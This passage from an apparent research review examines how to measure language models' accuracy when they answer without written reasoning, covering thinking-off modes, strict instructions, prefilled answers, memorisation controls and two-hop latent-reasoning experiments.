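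DeepSeek's results show why the Empty-Thinking Rate should be read alongside the judge's labels. In MMLU's miscellaneous area, which includes business and medicine, only about 3% of DeepSeek's responses were answer-only, but the judge found explicit inference in 55%. Roughly two fifths of the responses therefore contained either other text without a reasoning step or an answer that the program couldn't parse. This estimate is rough because the inference rate comes from a smaller sample of questions.

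### How far people agree with the judge

The Explicit Inference Rate relies on a language model to label other models' text, so Lei and colleagues compared this judge's labels with people's. They took 600 outputs, 100 from each benchmark. Of these, 198 had no visible text and needed no labelling. Five annotators independently labelled the other 402 with the same five labels as the judge, without knowing which model had written the text or whether its answer was right.

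The annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether the text contained explicit reasoning in an average of 98.8% of the 600 outputs. That figure includes 198 empty outputs, on which agreement was automatic. Each annotator disagreed with GPT-5.5 on about seven outputs on average, so agreement on the 402 texts that people read was about 98.2%. The annotators also agreed closely with one another on the same decision, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance).

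Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the annotators 96.7% of the time and with GPT-5.5 on 97.3% of more than 570,000 outputs. Opus found explicit inference in 98.6% of open-ended responses written with thinking off, so the result for mathematics doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

The program that calculates the Empty-Thinking Rate agreed with the researchers' manual check on 565 of 600 outputs about whether the visible text was empty. The other 35 differed because the program also required an answer in the permitted format. Some bare answers therefore failed on formatting alone, which would make the models look slightly less compliant than they were.

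High agreement shows that people and models can apply the rubric consistently, though only to visible text.

### A long answer on a hard contest

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, writes with its thinking mode on and off. They used AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The model scored 63% and averaged 11,395 tokens with thinking on, compared with 24% and 4,062 tokens with thinking off.

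An AIME answer in its wrapper needs perhaps ten tokens, so the model that scored 24% wrote long solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, turning thinking off shortened the same model's working but did not remove it. The model scored 92.8% with an average of 4,384 tokens when thinking was on, and 82.9% with an average of 958 tokens when it was off.

The prompt may have contributed, because a model that follows an instruction to reason step by step has to write out its reasoning somewhere. Wang and colleagues print an example in which the user gives Qwen3-8B this instruction with a geometry problem from AIME24 and asks for the final answer in a box. With thinking off, the model leaves its thinking block empty, works through numbered steps in the reply, writes "Wait — this is not correct", and finishes with 51. With thinking on, it finds the correct answer, 113.

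Wang and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often mark a point where a model reconsiders. Qwen3-8B produced 12,184 of them on AIME24 with thinking on and 184 with it off. On MATH500 the counts were 83,703 and 646. These figures come from the paper's tables, although its text attributes the 646 to AIME24. The table for Qwen3-14B also seems to swap the AIME24 accuracy and length between the two modes, since it lists 68% and 11,401 tokens under thinking off.

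The word counts show that the model sometimes reconsidered its work, but they are a poor test for reasoning in general. Wang and colleagues' example of a model that doesn't reason was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. It produced none of the listed words on MATH500, yet its responses averaged 703 tokens. A response of that length to a problem with a short answer is almost certainly a worked solution. The judge in Lei and colleagues' study would label it as explicit reasoning even if it didn't contain the word "wait".

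### Training that shortens the reply

Models like Qwen3 learn both modes from examples, some with a long reasoning trace and some without. Wang and colleagues trained models on controlled mixtures of mathematics examples to find out why reasoning leaks from one mode into the other. In one comparison, they trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B only on answers without a reasoning trace and another copy on a mixture of answers with and without one.

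The copy that had seen only no-thinking answers scored 53.1% on MATH500 and averaged 430 tokens. The hybrid copy, with its thinking turned off, scored 77.4% and averaged 2,971 tokens, nearly seven times as many. It also produced 64,622 of the reconsidering words, while the other copy produced none. On AIME24, the hybrid copy scored 23.3% and the other copy 2.3%. Two models from the same starting point can therefore have different "no-thinking" scores mainly because one writes more.

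The team then changed four features of the training, this time starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the effect on MATH500 responses with thinking off.

| Change in training | Examples | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | 20,000, then 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Thinking and no-thinking answers to different questions, instead of the same ones | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
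| Two no-thinking answers for every thinking one, instead of equal numbers | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first and the mixture afterwards, instead of the mixture throughout | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

All four changes shortened the replies. Wang and colleagues argue that the changes largely preserved accuracy, which holds for the first three at the sizes shown. Training in two phases lowered accuracy by 11 points with 80,000 examples and barely lowered it with 140,000. With the larger set, the average reply fell from 776 to 586 tokens.

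The final recipe combines the two-phase order with 140,000 examples. Compared with an ordinary mixture of 80,000, it reduced the average MATH500 response from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of reconsidering words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On MMLU's STEM questions, responses became about half as long, but accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. The most likely explanation is that the earlier model had relied on the reasoning it wrote with thinking supposedly off.

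None of these changes produced an answer-only model. Even the copy trained only on no-thinking answers averaged 430 tokens on MATH500, so its training examples presumably contained worked solutions. In this line of research, "no-think" means a solution without a long exploratory trace before it. Training a model to give only the final answer would require examples without worked solutions.

The gains also depended on the subject. All the training examples were mathematics problems, and increasing their number from 20,000 to 140,000 cut the average AIME24 response by more than three quarters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same increase cut the average only from 5,503 to 4,583 tokens. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to be brief on mathematics will be brief elsewhere.

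### What follows a dummy thinking block

Some models have no setting that turns thinking off, but an evaluator who runs one locally can fill in its thinking block. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that normally writes a long reasoning trace. They filled the block with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, closed the block, and had the model continue from there. They called the method NoThinking.

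Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and formal proof, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than ordinary thinking. It did worse on most of them when each model had one attempt per problem, but caught up when models had many attempts and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. With both methods held to about 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC mathematics contest, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking scored 28.9%.

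The title could give the impression that the model answered these problems without reasoning. The examples in the appendix rule that out. In one, the model has to find xy, where x and y are both greater than 1 and

logₓ(yˣ) = log_y(x⁴ʸ) = 10

Although the prompt includes an instruction to answer "directly without any thinking process" and the dummy block comes before the reply, the model still writes a 373-token solution. It brings the exponents down to get logₓ(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y). Because these logarithms are reciprocals, it sets 10/x equal to 2y/5, which gives 2xy = 50 and xy = 25.

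Each line uses a result from the line before, whereas an answer-only response would have contained just a boxed 25. With thinking on, the model used 6,099 tokens on the same problem, including a long numerical search, so the dummy block removed much of the text but left the derivation in place.

The programming example is similar. The prompt asks for a solution without the thinking process, but the model explains its approach in a numbered list before writing the code. Code makes an answer-only response harder to define, because the answer is itself a long text that the model composes step by step. The explanation before the code is easier to classify as forbidden text.

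Ma and colleagues explicitly define NoThinking as skipping the thinking block and going straight to the "final solution and answer". They were studying whether long traces are worth the extra tokens, and they found that a model can often do without the long exploratory trace if it still writes a solution. The model that scored 51.3% on the AMC contest had about 700 tokens to work in, so its score doesn't measure how well it does when it writes only an answer.

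### Using a non-thinking score

A published non-thinking score is close to an answer-only score if nearly every response was a bare answer. Qwen3-32B's results on BoolQ and StrategyQA meet that condition. For a commercial model, an evaluator would also need evidence that the provider's system generated no hidden reasoning tokens.

On open-ended mathematics, the score is very weak evidence of answer-only ability. It is probably an upper limit, since written working usually helps, but it could be far above the model's answer-only score. Even the upper limit isn't guaranteed, because written reasoning can occasionally make a model worse. On BoolQ, Qwen3-235B scored 90.4% with thinking off and 87.3% when the researchers asked for written steps.

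With thinking off, Qwen3-32B answered 69.1% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and 38.0% of its responses contained only an answer. Even if all of those were correct, at least 31 of the 69 percentage points came from responses with other text. For Qwen3-235B on MMLU, the same subtraction gives at least 54 of 86 points. The calculation needs only the score and the Empty-Thinking Rate, so developers could make their non-thinking scores much more useful by publishing that rate with them.

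The rate has to be reported separately for each kind of question, because an overall figure of 80% could come from a model that answers every factual question directly but works through every calculation in writing. On a time-horizon test, those calculations would tend to be the longer tasks.

Keeping only the responses that give just an answer would not fix the score, because it would change the mix of questions. In Qwen3-32B's MMLU results, this would keep every sociology question and remove every abstract algebra question.

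## Experiments with stricter instructions and prefilled answers

Evaluators can more strictly enforce answer-only responses from a model whose thinking is off by telling it to write only the answer or by prefilling the start of the answer. Lei and colleagues found that both methods sharply cut average accuracy on open-ended mathematics. Accuracy may have dropped because the models needed the working they had been writing, or because an unfamiliar format kept them from giving answers they were able to find. An answer-only horizon should reflect only the loss of working, so evaluators need a way to separate the two effects.

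### Soft and strict instructions

Each instruction was one sentence added to the thinking-off prompt. The soft one was "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." The strict one was "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

On open-ended mathematics, the strict instruction lowered the Explicit Inference Rate from 99.69% to 62.00%. For the five models with thinking fully off, answer-only responses rose from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on multiple-choice questions, where the rate dropped from 45.57% to 5.39% and the same five models lost an average of about 2 points on MMLU and 7 on MMLU-Pro. On yes/no questions, the rate fell from 5.15% to 0.12% and accuracy stayed at about 85%.

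The averages for mathematics hide a difference between models that followed the instruction and models that didn't. The table shows the change in accuracy from thinking off to the strict instruction, and the share of responses under the strict instruction that contained only an answer.

| Model | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: answer-only | MATH: change in accuracy | MATH: answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
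| Qwen3-4B | +0.1 | 0.0% | +0.5 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.9 | 0.5% | −1.8 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | −49.0 | 93.2% | −6.2 | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −25.1 | 86.8% | −16.9 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | −22.7 | 100% | −28.5 | 99.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +11.0 | 0.0% | +12.6 | 0.0% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B kept writing out their working, and their scores barely fell. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction not to nearly every time, and its score fell by 23 points on one benchmark and 29 on the other. The average drop of 15 points across the five models therefore understates how much a model's score falls when it answers without working, because the average includes the two Qwen models.

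Qwen3-32B's result on GSM8K is the clearest of the three Qwen3 results. Its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%, and 6.8% of its responses still broke the answer-only rule. Depending on how many of those were correct, its accuracy on the answer-only responses was between 40% and 48%. The same calculation is useless for MATH, where almost three quarters of its responses broke the rule.

Gemini's accuracy rose, although none of its responses counted as answer-only. Formatting may partly explain the increase. Across the five settings without a prefilled answer, only 87% of Gemini's responses contained an answer box that a program could read, compared with 99.9% of GPT-5.4's. If the strict instruction made Gemini use the box more often, its score could have risen without any improvement in its mathematics.

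The soft instruction, which allowed a few words, lowered accuracy more than the strict one, which banned all reasoning, in five of the six mathematics comparisons across the three Qwen3 models. The largest gap was for Qwen3-32B on MATH, where it scored 72.3% with thinking off, 66.1% under the strict instruction and 36.9% under the soft one. None of its soft-instruction responses counted as answer-only, because each contained a lead-in. The average relevance of that text to the question was 0.306, about the same as for the bare phrase "The correct answer is:", so most of the responses probably contained little working. For this model on this benchmark, the soft instruction suppressed reasoning better than the strict one.

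An evaluator who tried only the strict wording would have measured nearly twice the accuracy for Qwen3-32B on MATH. This difference was not predictable from the wording of the two sentences.

### What happened when the answer was already started

For the prefilled runs, Lei and colleagues began the model's turn with "The answer is" and an opened answer box, so the next token the model wrote was already inside the box. They tested four models this way, on 5,687 questions each. The table compares the models' average accuracy with their accuracy under the earlier settings. The strict figures come from adding the published differences to the prefilled scores.

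| Answer space | Thinking off | Strict instruction | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.85% | 83.93% | 74.66% |
| Multiple choice | 77.68% | 72.68% | 59.93% |
| Open-ended | 83.78% | 71.60% | 32.76% |

Prefilling makes the model give its answer first, but the model can keep writing afterward. Asked about a pear, Qwen3-235B answered "no" and then explained that pears usually float because they are less dense than water. Asked whether a crab could stretch out on a king-size mattress, it answered "yes", compared the sizes, and corrected itself to "no".

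Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, so the crab answer counted as "yes" despite the correction. This is the right rule for an answer-only measurement, because a model can't use an explanation it hasn't written yet. The rule also makes some non-compliant responses informative, because the first answer still measures direct answering. On 2,000 open-ended questions, only 1% of Qwen3-4B's responses were answer-only, because it nearly always went on to write a solution. Its first answers were right 18.6% of the time. On at least 911 of the questions, it later wrote a second box with different contents. Scoring the last box instead could have added tens of percentage points to the accuracy reported as answer-only.

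First-box scoring doesn't catch reasoning inside the box. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen3-235B filled the box with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160", writing the calculation before the result. Lei and colleagues removed the whole first box before checking for forbidden text, so a response like this can pass as answer-only. Qwen3-235B's 94% answer-only rate on open-ended questions may therefore include some written calculations. A stricter checker would accept only a bare number or expression in the box and flag any equals sign.

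In 1,856 of the 22,748 responses, the first box was empty, never closed, or held nothing the scoring program could read as an answer. DeepSeek produced 1,854 of these. In one, it left the box empty and then wrote that the answer was no, because Hawaii is a state, not a territory. In another, it wrote "B" and never closed the box. Both responses scored zero, although a person could see what the model had answered.

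These failures affected about 28% of DeepSeek's yes/no responses, 46% of its multiple-choice responses and 23% of its open-ended ones. By a rough calculation, if every unusable answer had been right, DeepSeek would have scored about 84% on yes/no questions, 90% on multiple choice and 61% on open-ended problems. With thinking off, its scores work out at about 83%, 86% and 87%. Unusable answers could therefore account for all of its loss on the first two, but at least 26 points of its loss on open-ended problems must have another cause. The comparison is imperfect because the prefilled runs used a different version of DeepSeek.

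Most of the nine-point average loss on yes/no questions comes from one model, so it is weak evidence about prefilling in general. DeepSeek accounts for roughly 6.7 points, while each of the three Qwen3 models lost less than half a point when the mix of questions was held constant. About 2.3 points come from a change in that mix. BoolQ is easier than StrategyQA, and it made up 83% of the yes/no questions that the two smaller Qwen3 models answered with thinking off but only 59% in the prefilled runs.

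On open-ended mathematics, in contrast, all four models lost between 45 and 61 points, and the Qwen3 models had almost no broken boxes.

Putting the same opening in the user's message did very little to prevent written reasoning, because the model could still write its working before the answer. Qwen3-32B scored 93.6% on GSM8K in this condition, and none of its responses was answer-only. On MMLU, Qwen3-235B's share of answer-only responses fell from 32.3% with no opening to 7.3% with the opening in the user's message.

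### Prefilling open models and instructing closed ones

Evaluators who include commercial models may have to use both methods. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) used both in *The Illusion of Reasoning* to look for benchmark answers that models had memorised. For open models, they prefilled an opening similar to Lei and colleagues'. They could not prefill OpenAI's models, so they ended the prompt with an instruction to put only the final answer in a box, with no reasoning or explanation before or after it.

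The instruction worked well on the two OpenAI models tested. GPT-5.1 answered without showing its working on 99.2% of MATH-500 problems and GPT-4o on 94.2%, and both did so on every GSM8K problem. GPT-5.1's average response to a MATH-500 problem shrank from 675 characters to 14, and the provider reported zero reasoning tokens for every forced response from either model. GPT-5.4 also complied almost perfectly in Lei and colleagues' study. Lan and colleagues warn that such prompts may stop working as developers train commercial models to rely more on step-by-step reasoning.

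With the instruction, GPT-5.1 answered 54.9% of GSM8K problems and 39.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly. A Qwen3 model with prefilled answers, apparently the 8-billion-parameter version used elsewhere in the paper, scored 27.8% and 29.4%. The gap reflects differences in both ability and method. Running both methods on the open model would show how much the method contributes.

Lei and colleagues compared a strict instruction with a prefilled answer on multiple-choice questions, and the two methods gave similar scores when both suppressed written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, whose responses were at least 99% answer-only under either method, averaged 69.2% over MMLU and MMLU-Pro with the strict instruction and 68.1% with a prefilled answer. The prefilled runs used a sample of the questions, so a one-point difference means little. Qwen3-235B appeared to do much better with the instruction, at 80.7%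 against 72.8%. But only 54% of its MMLU-Pro responses with the instruction were answer-only, so it was still reasoning in writing on many of the others.

Memorised answers can make an answer-only score too high. Lan and colleagues gave models each benchmark question and a copy with the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one pair, the original asks for the average number of pages in 6 books that make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, so the answer is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. The copy has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, which gives 270. A model that can do the calculation should solve both, but one that has memorised the first answer will struggle with the copy. Human raters judged the two versions equally difficult in 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs.

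The effect was large for models whose developers had trained them on the questions. With a prefilled answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got 49.3% of the original MATH training problems right and 31.3% of the copies. On GSM1K, a set of problems published after the model was trained, its scores were nearly the same, at 23.3% and 22.2%. Written reasoning hid the effect, because the same model scored 95.8% on the GSM8K originals and 96.2% on the copies when it could write out its working.

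Among the commercial models, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 problems and 32.9% on the copies. GPT-5.1's two-point gap was too small to count as evidence of memorisation. These benchmarks are old and widely copied, so anyone who uses public mathematics problems to measure an answer-only time horizon should include renumbered versions.

### One set of questions in three forms

Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical-answer questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro in two ways to separate the effect of the answer space from that of the content. In the yes/no form, the model has to decide whether a proposed answer is correct. In the open-ended form, it has to produce the number without any options. The table gives Qwen3-32B's results.

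| Form of the question | Thinking off: accuracy | Thinking off: answer-only | Thinking off: explicit inference | Strict: accuracy | Strict: answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.90% | 69.6% | 100% |
| Multiple choice (original) | 77.8% | 10.5% | 86.95% | 52.9% | 94.1% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.14% | 40.4% | 82.7% |

With thinking off, changing the multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions barely affected accuracy but made the model about six times as likely to give only the answer. Removing the options made it less likely to do so and lowered accuracy by 25 points. Part of that drop may come from the marking, which compares exact numerical values. A model that rounds differently can still pick the nearest option, but its open-ended answer is marked wrong.

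One example shows how a question's form affects whether Qwen3-32B writes out its reasoning. The task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is w, then 5w² = 125, so w = 5 and the area is 50. With thinking off, the model wrote out this derivation for all three forms. Under the strict instruction, it answered just "yes" to the yes/no form and "C" to the multiple-choice form, but still wrote the whole derivation for the open-ended form. When the team prefilled the answer, the model wrote 50 immediately, so it could solve the open-ended form without writing out the derivation.

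Guessing explains much of the large difference between the strict scores in the table. If half the proposed answers in the yes/no form were right, as in a related test by the same team, a model that knew 39% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 69.6%. The same correction for guessing gives a figure between 37% and 48% for the multiple-choice form, which had between four and ten options. Guessing hardly helps in the open-ended form, where the score is 40.4%. Qwen3-32B may therefore have been able to work out roughly two in five of these answers without writing, whichever form the question took. The agreement could be partly luck, since some responses were non-compliant and the open-ended marking is harsh on rounding.

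### Lost working or an unfamiliar format

If models lose accuracy because they can no longer write out their working, they should do worse on questions that need working and about as well as before on questions that don't. If the answer-only format itself lowers accuracy, they should also do worse on questions they can answer from memory.

The strict instruction is a good test of whether writing text before the answer helps on multiple-choice questions, because it made some models stop doing so on nearly every item. Removing the text barely lowered their accuracy. In professional law, Qwen3-4B's share of answer-only responses rose from 11.5% to 100%, and its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.2%. On social science questions, DeepSeek's share rose from 2.2% to 99.9%, and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

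The same change lowered accuracy sharply in subjects that need several steps. Qwen3-4B fell from 73.0% to 58.7% in formal logic, and Qwen3-32B fell from 93.1% to 73.5% in college physics. All these questions had the same answer format and instruction, so an unfamiliar format can't easily explain why the loss appeared in physics and logic but not in law. Shuffling the options under the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by less than a point, and the model chose the same underlying answer 88% of the time.

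A different way of reading the answer supports this. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, closed the model's reasoning block and compared the probabilities it gave each option letter as the next token, so a badly formatted reply was impossible. With no reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. As its size would suggest, this is between the scores of Qwen3-4B (48.4%) and Qwen3-32B (57.8%) in Lei and colleagues' written test with the strict instruction. If writing the reply had hidden much of the models' ability, the method without a written reply should have given a clearly higher score.

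The evidence on open-ended mathematics is weaker, and a time-horizon test would depend on questions of that kind. The loss there is too large for badly formatted boxes to explain, and it appears even in models that formatted their answers correctly. But a model can format its answer correctly and still score lower than it could without written reasoning. Models learn to write a solution before the boxed answer, so starting with the box is unusual for them, and a model could fill it with a poor guess even if a better prompt would have produced the right number. The missing working probably explains most of the 51-point drop, because these problems need several dependent steps, but the experiments don't show how much of the drop the format caused.

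Format problems can be that large elsewhere. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, light clean-up of the models' answers raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that an incorrect chat template, supplied with a copy of the model, lowered scores by about 5 points on multiple-choice questions and 6 on free-form ones. Prefilling a local model depends on its chat template, so a mistake in the template could look like a weakness in direct answering.

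### Controls that would separate them

The most direct test of the format explanation would be to put five or ten example problems in the prompt, each followed only by its answer in the required box. The examples would make the format familiar without letting the model write out its reasoning on the new problem. They should differ from the test problems so that the model can't simply copy a method or a typical answer. If accuracy rose from 33% to 60% and the responses still contained only answers, the lower score would have mostly reflected poor prompting. If accuracy hardly changed, the loss of written reasoning would be the better explanation. The prompts that Lei and colleagues print contain no such examples.

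Trying several prompt wordings would test the same thing with less effort. The wordings should be compared only where compliance is similar, because a wording that allows more written reasoning will usually produce a higher score. If five wordings all produced answer-only responses and scored within two points of one another, that would be good evidence that the wording isn't lowering the score much. If the scores ranged over 20 points, the highest would be closer to what the model can do. The evaluator should choose the best wording on a separate set of questions, since the highest of several scores on the test itself would partly reflect luck and exaggerate the result.

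Easy questions can show whether the format works. A model that adds 42 and 79 correctly in ordinary conversation should also do so after a prefilled opening. If it gets one easy sum in five wrong, its failures on harder problems can't all be attributed to the lack of written reasoning. The easy questions should require the same kinds of answer as the hard ones, including fractions and long expressions, because a model may handle the format well for whole numbers and badly for anything else. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which studied whether longer reasoning harms accuracy, used 14 control questions in a similar way. Accuracy on the controls stayed near 82% in all five conditions, so the prompts or the scoring were unlikely to have caused the changes on the other questions.

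Without such a check, a very low score is hard to interpret, because a model could score at chance either because it needs to write out its reasoning or because the prompt confused it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a prompt that allowed only a letter was suitable for commonsense questions, but with the same prompt the base model scored 29.6% on logic questions, where guessing would give 33%.

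Evaluators can also score each response twice, once by the strict rules and once for whether the right answer appears in any recognisable form before any reasoning. DeepSeek's unclosed "B" would fail the strict score and pass the lenient one. Its response about Hawaii would also pass the lenient score, because "no" comes before the explanation. The gap between the two scores shows how many correct answers were rejected only for their format. If a response has no readable answer, evaluators can ask for the answer again without allowing any reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) used a similar step on a 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K responses. The step recovered correct answers in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for a full two-round revision, which suggests that many of the original failures were formatting errors. In an answer-only test, the second request must not include any working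 from the first attempt, because the model could copy the result from it.

The required format should also be as plain as possible. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026), researchers damaged or compressed models and recorded which abilities failed first. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors were broken templates when a task required the model to give its answer twice, compared with 0.2% when it had to write a bare answer. Undamaged models will break templates less often, but the comparison suggests using a prefilled "The answer is" without a box. The evaluator could then take the first number the model writes, provided that the rest of the answer contains no calculation.

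## How two-hop studies exclude written reasoning

A program can't reliably find a calculation by searching a reply, because a calculation can be written in so many ways. Written reasoning is easier to detect in two-hop studies, because researchers know in advance what the forbidden step looks like. A two-hop question joins two facts and leaves out the link between them, called the bridge entity. The question "Who married the singer of 'Imagine'?" doesn't name John Lennon, but a model has to identify him to get from the song to Yoko Ono. If Lennon's name appears in the reply before the answer, the model has written down its first step.

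Researchers have spent several years working out how to keep written steps, lucky guesses and memorised answers from affecting scores on two-hop questions. This work is useful to an evaluator measuring time horizons, even though two-hop questions are too short to give one.

### Filling in a blank

Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote their questions as unfinished sentences and instructed the model to fill in the blank. In one, the model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. This wording suits an answer-only test because a name completes the sentence, which leaves little room for an explanation.

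A model can still fail to follow the instruction, so Yang and colleagues also removed correct responses that stated the bridge, such as "1984, so the United States". They did the same with correct responses that listed several candidates. Otherwise, a program that searches for the right answer anywhere in the reply would accept "South Korea, Spain or the United States".

A question also has to be usable for the model being tested. A model that can't recall when Johansson was born will probably fail, but the failure doesn't show whether it can combine two facts. Another model might answer "the United States" because Johansson is American, without using the year. Removing such questions separately for each model leaves the models with different sets, and one set may be much easier than another. Yang and colleagues therefore compared models on the questions that were usable for all of them.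 This shared set can only shrink as more models are added, and it favours facts that every model has learned.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. GPT-6 Astra's answers to Rohan Subramani's multi-hop questions suggest that newer models do much better, although Subramani did not screen his questions in the same way.

The stricter procedure cut the measured success rate to about a third of its original value. The procedure combined several filters, and those against shortcuts and guessing also removed successes, so the drop cannot be attributed to written reasoning alone. Applying the filters one at a time, and publishing the score after each, would show how much of the drop came from excluding written reasoning.

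### Direct answers about invented people

Screening real questions can't fully rule out memorised answers, because searching everything a model read in training is extremely difficult. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by teaching models facts about people who don't exist. ("Latent" reasoning is reasoning that the model doesn't write down.)

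One two-hop study used 693 sets of three invented names: a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge between the two facts. Each name was a single token for Llama 3, so the model could produce the city in one forward pass.

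For 450 of the sets, the training data included both separate facts and, to teach the models to combine facts, the two-hop question answered once with the written step and once directly. For the other 243 sets, the models learned only the separate facts, and the team kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question and answer, the training data came to 68,580 pairs.

Balesni and colleagues used several measures to get direct answers:

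- The system message, a standing instruction placed before the question, was "Answer the following questions directly, without any other text before or after your answer." The models had seen the same message in training.
- Each test prompt contained 20 worked examples from the training data, and these stayed the same for every question.
- The two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, could write only tokens that belonged to valid answers, plus the token that ends a reply.
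- If a reply contained the right answer, the team checked that it did not also contain the bridge.

The bridge check mattered mainly for the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because an open model that could write only city names had little opportunity to mention a spouse.

All four models learned the separate facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

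For the open models, the team also calculated the loss on the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer less probability. The loss can reveal partial ability, because a model that ranks the right city second would get the question wrong but have a lower loss than a model that was guessing. The loss was about the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled at random between the questions. The model doesn't have to write a reply for this measurement, so non-compliant text could not have affected it.

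### Spurious failures and spurious successes

Balesni and colleagues show that language models can combine two separately learned facts without written reasoning, although this experiment on its own would suggest that they can't. They call such a result a spurious failure, meaning that an artificial set-up hides an ability the model has.

When the two facts about each set of names were in the same training document and the rest of the set-up was unchanged, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions directly. It also answered some correctly without special training when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other sets. The answer format alone therefore can't explain why the models failed in the first experiment.

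Their strongest evidence comes from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the team taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala, then asked about the creator or release year of her favourite language without naming it. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. Dividing 20 by 65 suggests that it combined the facts in about three in ten cases where it knew both, but this estimate is rough because the averages cover very different questions. Because Nadia is invented, no document from the model's original training could have linked her to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts internally.

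Balesni and colleagues suspect that models fail with two invented facts because the bridge is an output in one fact and an input in the other. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to produce "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay". A model that writes the name can then read it as input for the second step. A model that answers directly has to use its internal version of the name instead, and training may never have prepared it to do so.

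They also tested a simpler explanation, that the facts were stored in the wrong order. A forward pass moves up through the layers, so the network must look up the first fact in a lower layer than the second. If facts were stored at random and their order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered about half the questions. Training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones didn't help, and neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the network for representing the bridge internally.

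Accuracy alone can exaggerate a failure. In one variation, Llama 3 8B learned both facts from the same document, separated by facts about other invented people. With three sets of these facts between them, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten sets, accuracy fell to chance, but the model's loss was still better than random guessing would give, so it had learned something that its answers didn't show.

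The opposite error is a spurious success, in which the model gets the right answer without combining the facts. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" could answer from a sentence someone may have written about Yoko Ono and the song that never mentions Lennon. Balesni and colleagues used two filters against this when they tested commercial and open models on real facts. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts, and they dropped questions that it could answer with either the starting entity or the first relation missing, because a model that can name the spouse without being told the song is probably guessing.

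These filters can't detect whether the model has memorised the answer to the whole question, and Balesni and colleagues don't treat success on real facts as proof of latent reasoning. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because they could not always suppress the chain of thought. Leaving these models out helped keep written reasoning out of the direct-answer condition, but the results don't cover the kind of model that now matters most for oversight.

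### How newer studies get direct answers

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in five languages, relying on an instruction to answer briefly with only the answer. Without this instruction, the models tended to drift into a multiple-choice format. The team kept a question only if the model answered both separate facts correctly in the language being tested and failed two incomplete versions of the question in all five languages. This screened for guessing more broadly than Balesni and colleagues had.

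Llama answered 3,538 of its 10,059 remaining English questions correctly, or 35%. The published counts imply that Qwen answered 1,700 of 4,101 correctly, or 41%. In Spanish, Llama scored higher, at 33% to Qwen's 25%. These results don't show which model is better at combining facts, because the screening left them with different questions. Ranking them would require a shared set of questions, like the one Yang and colleagues used.

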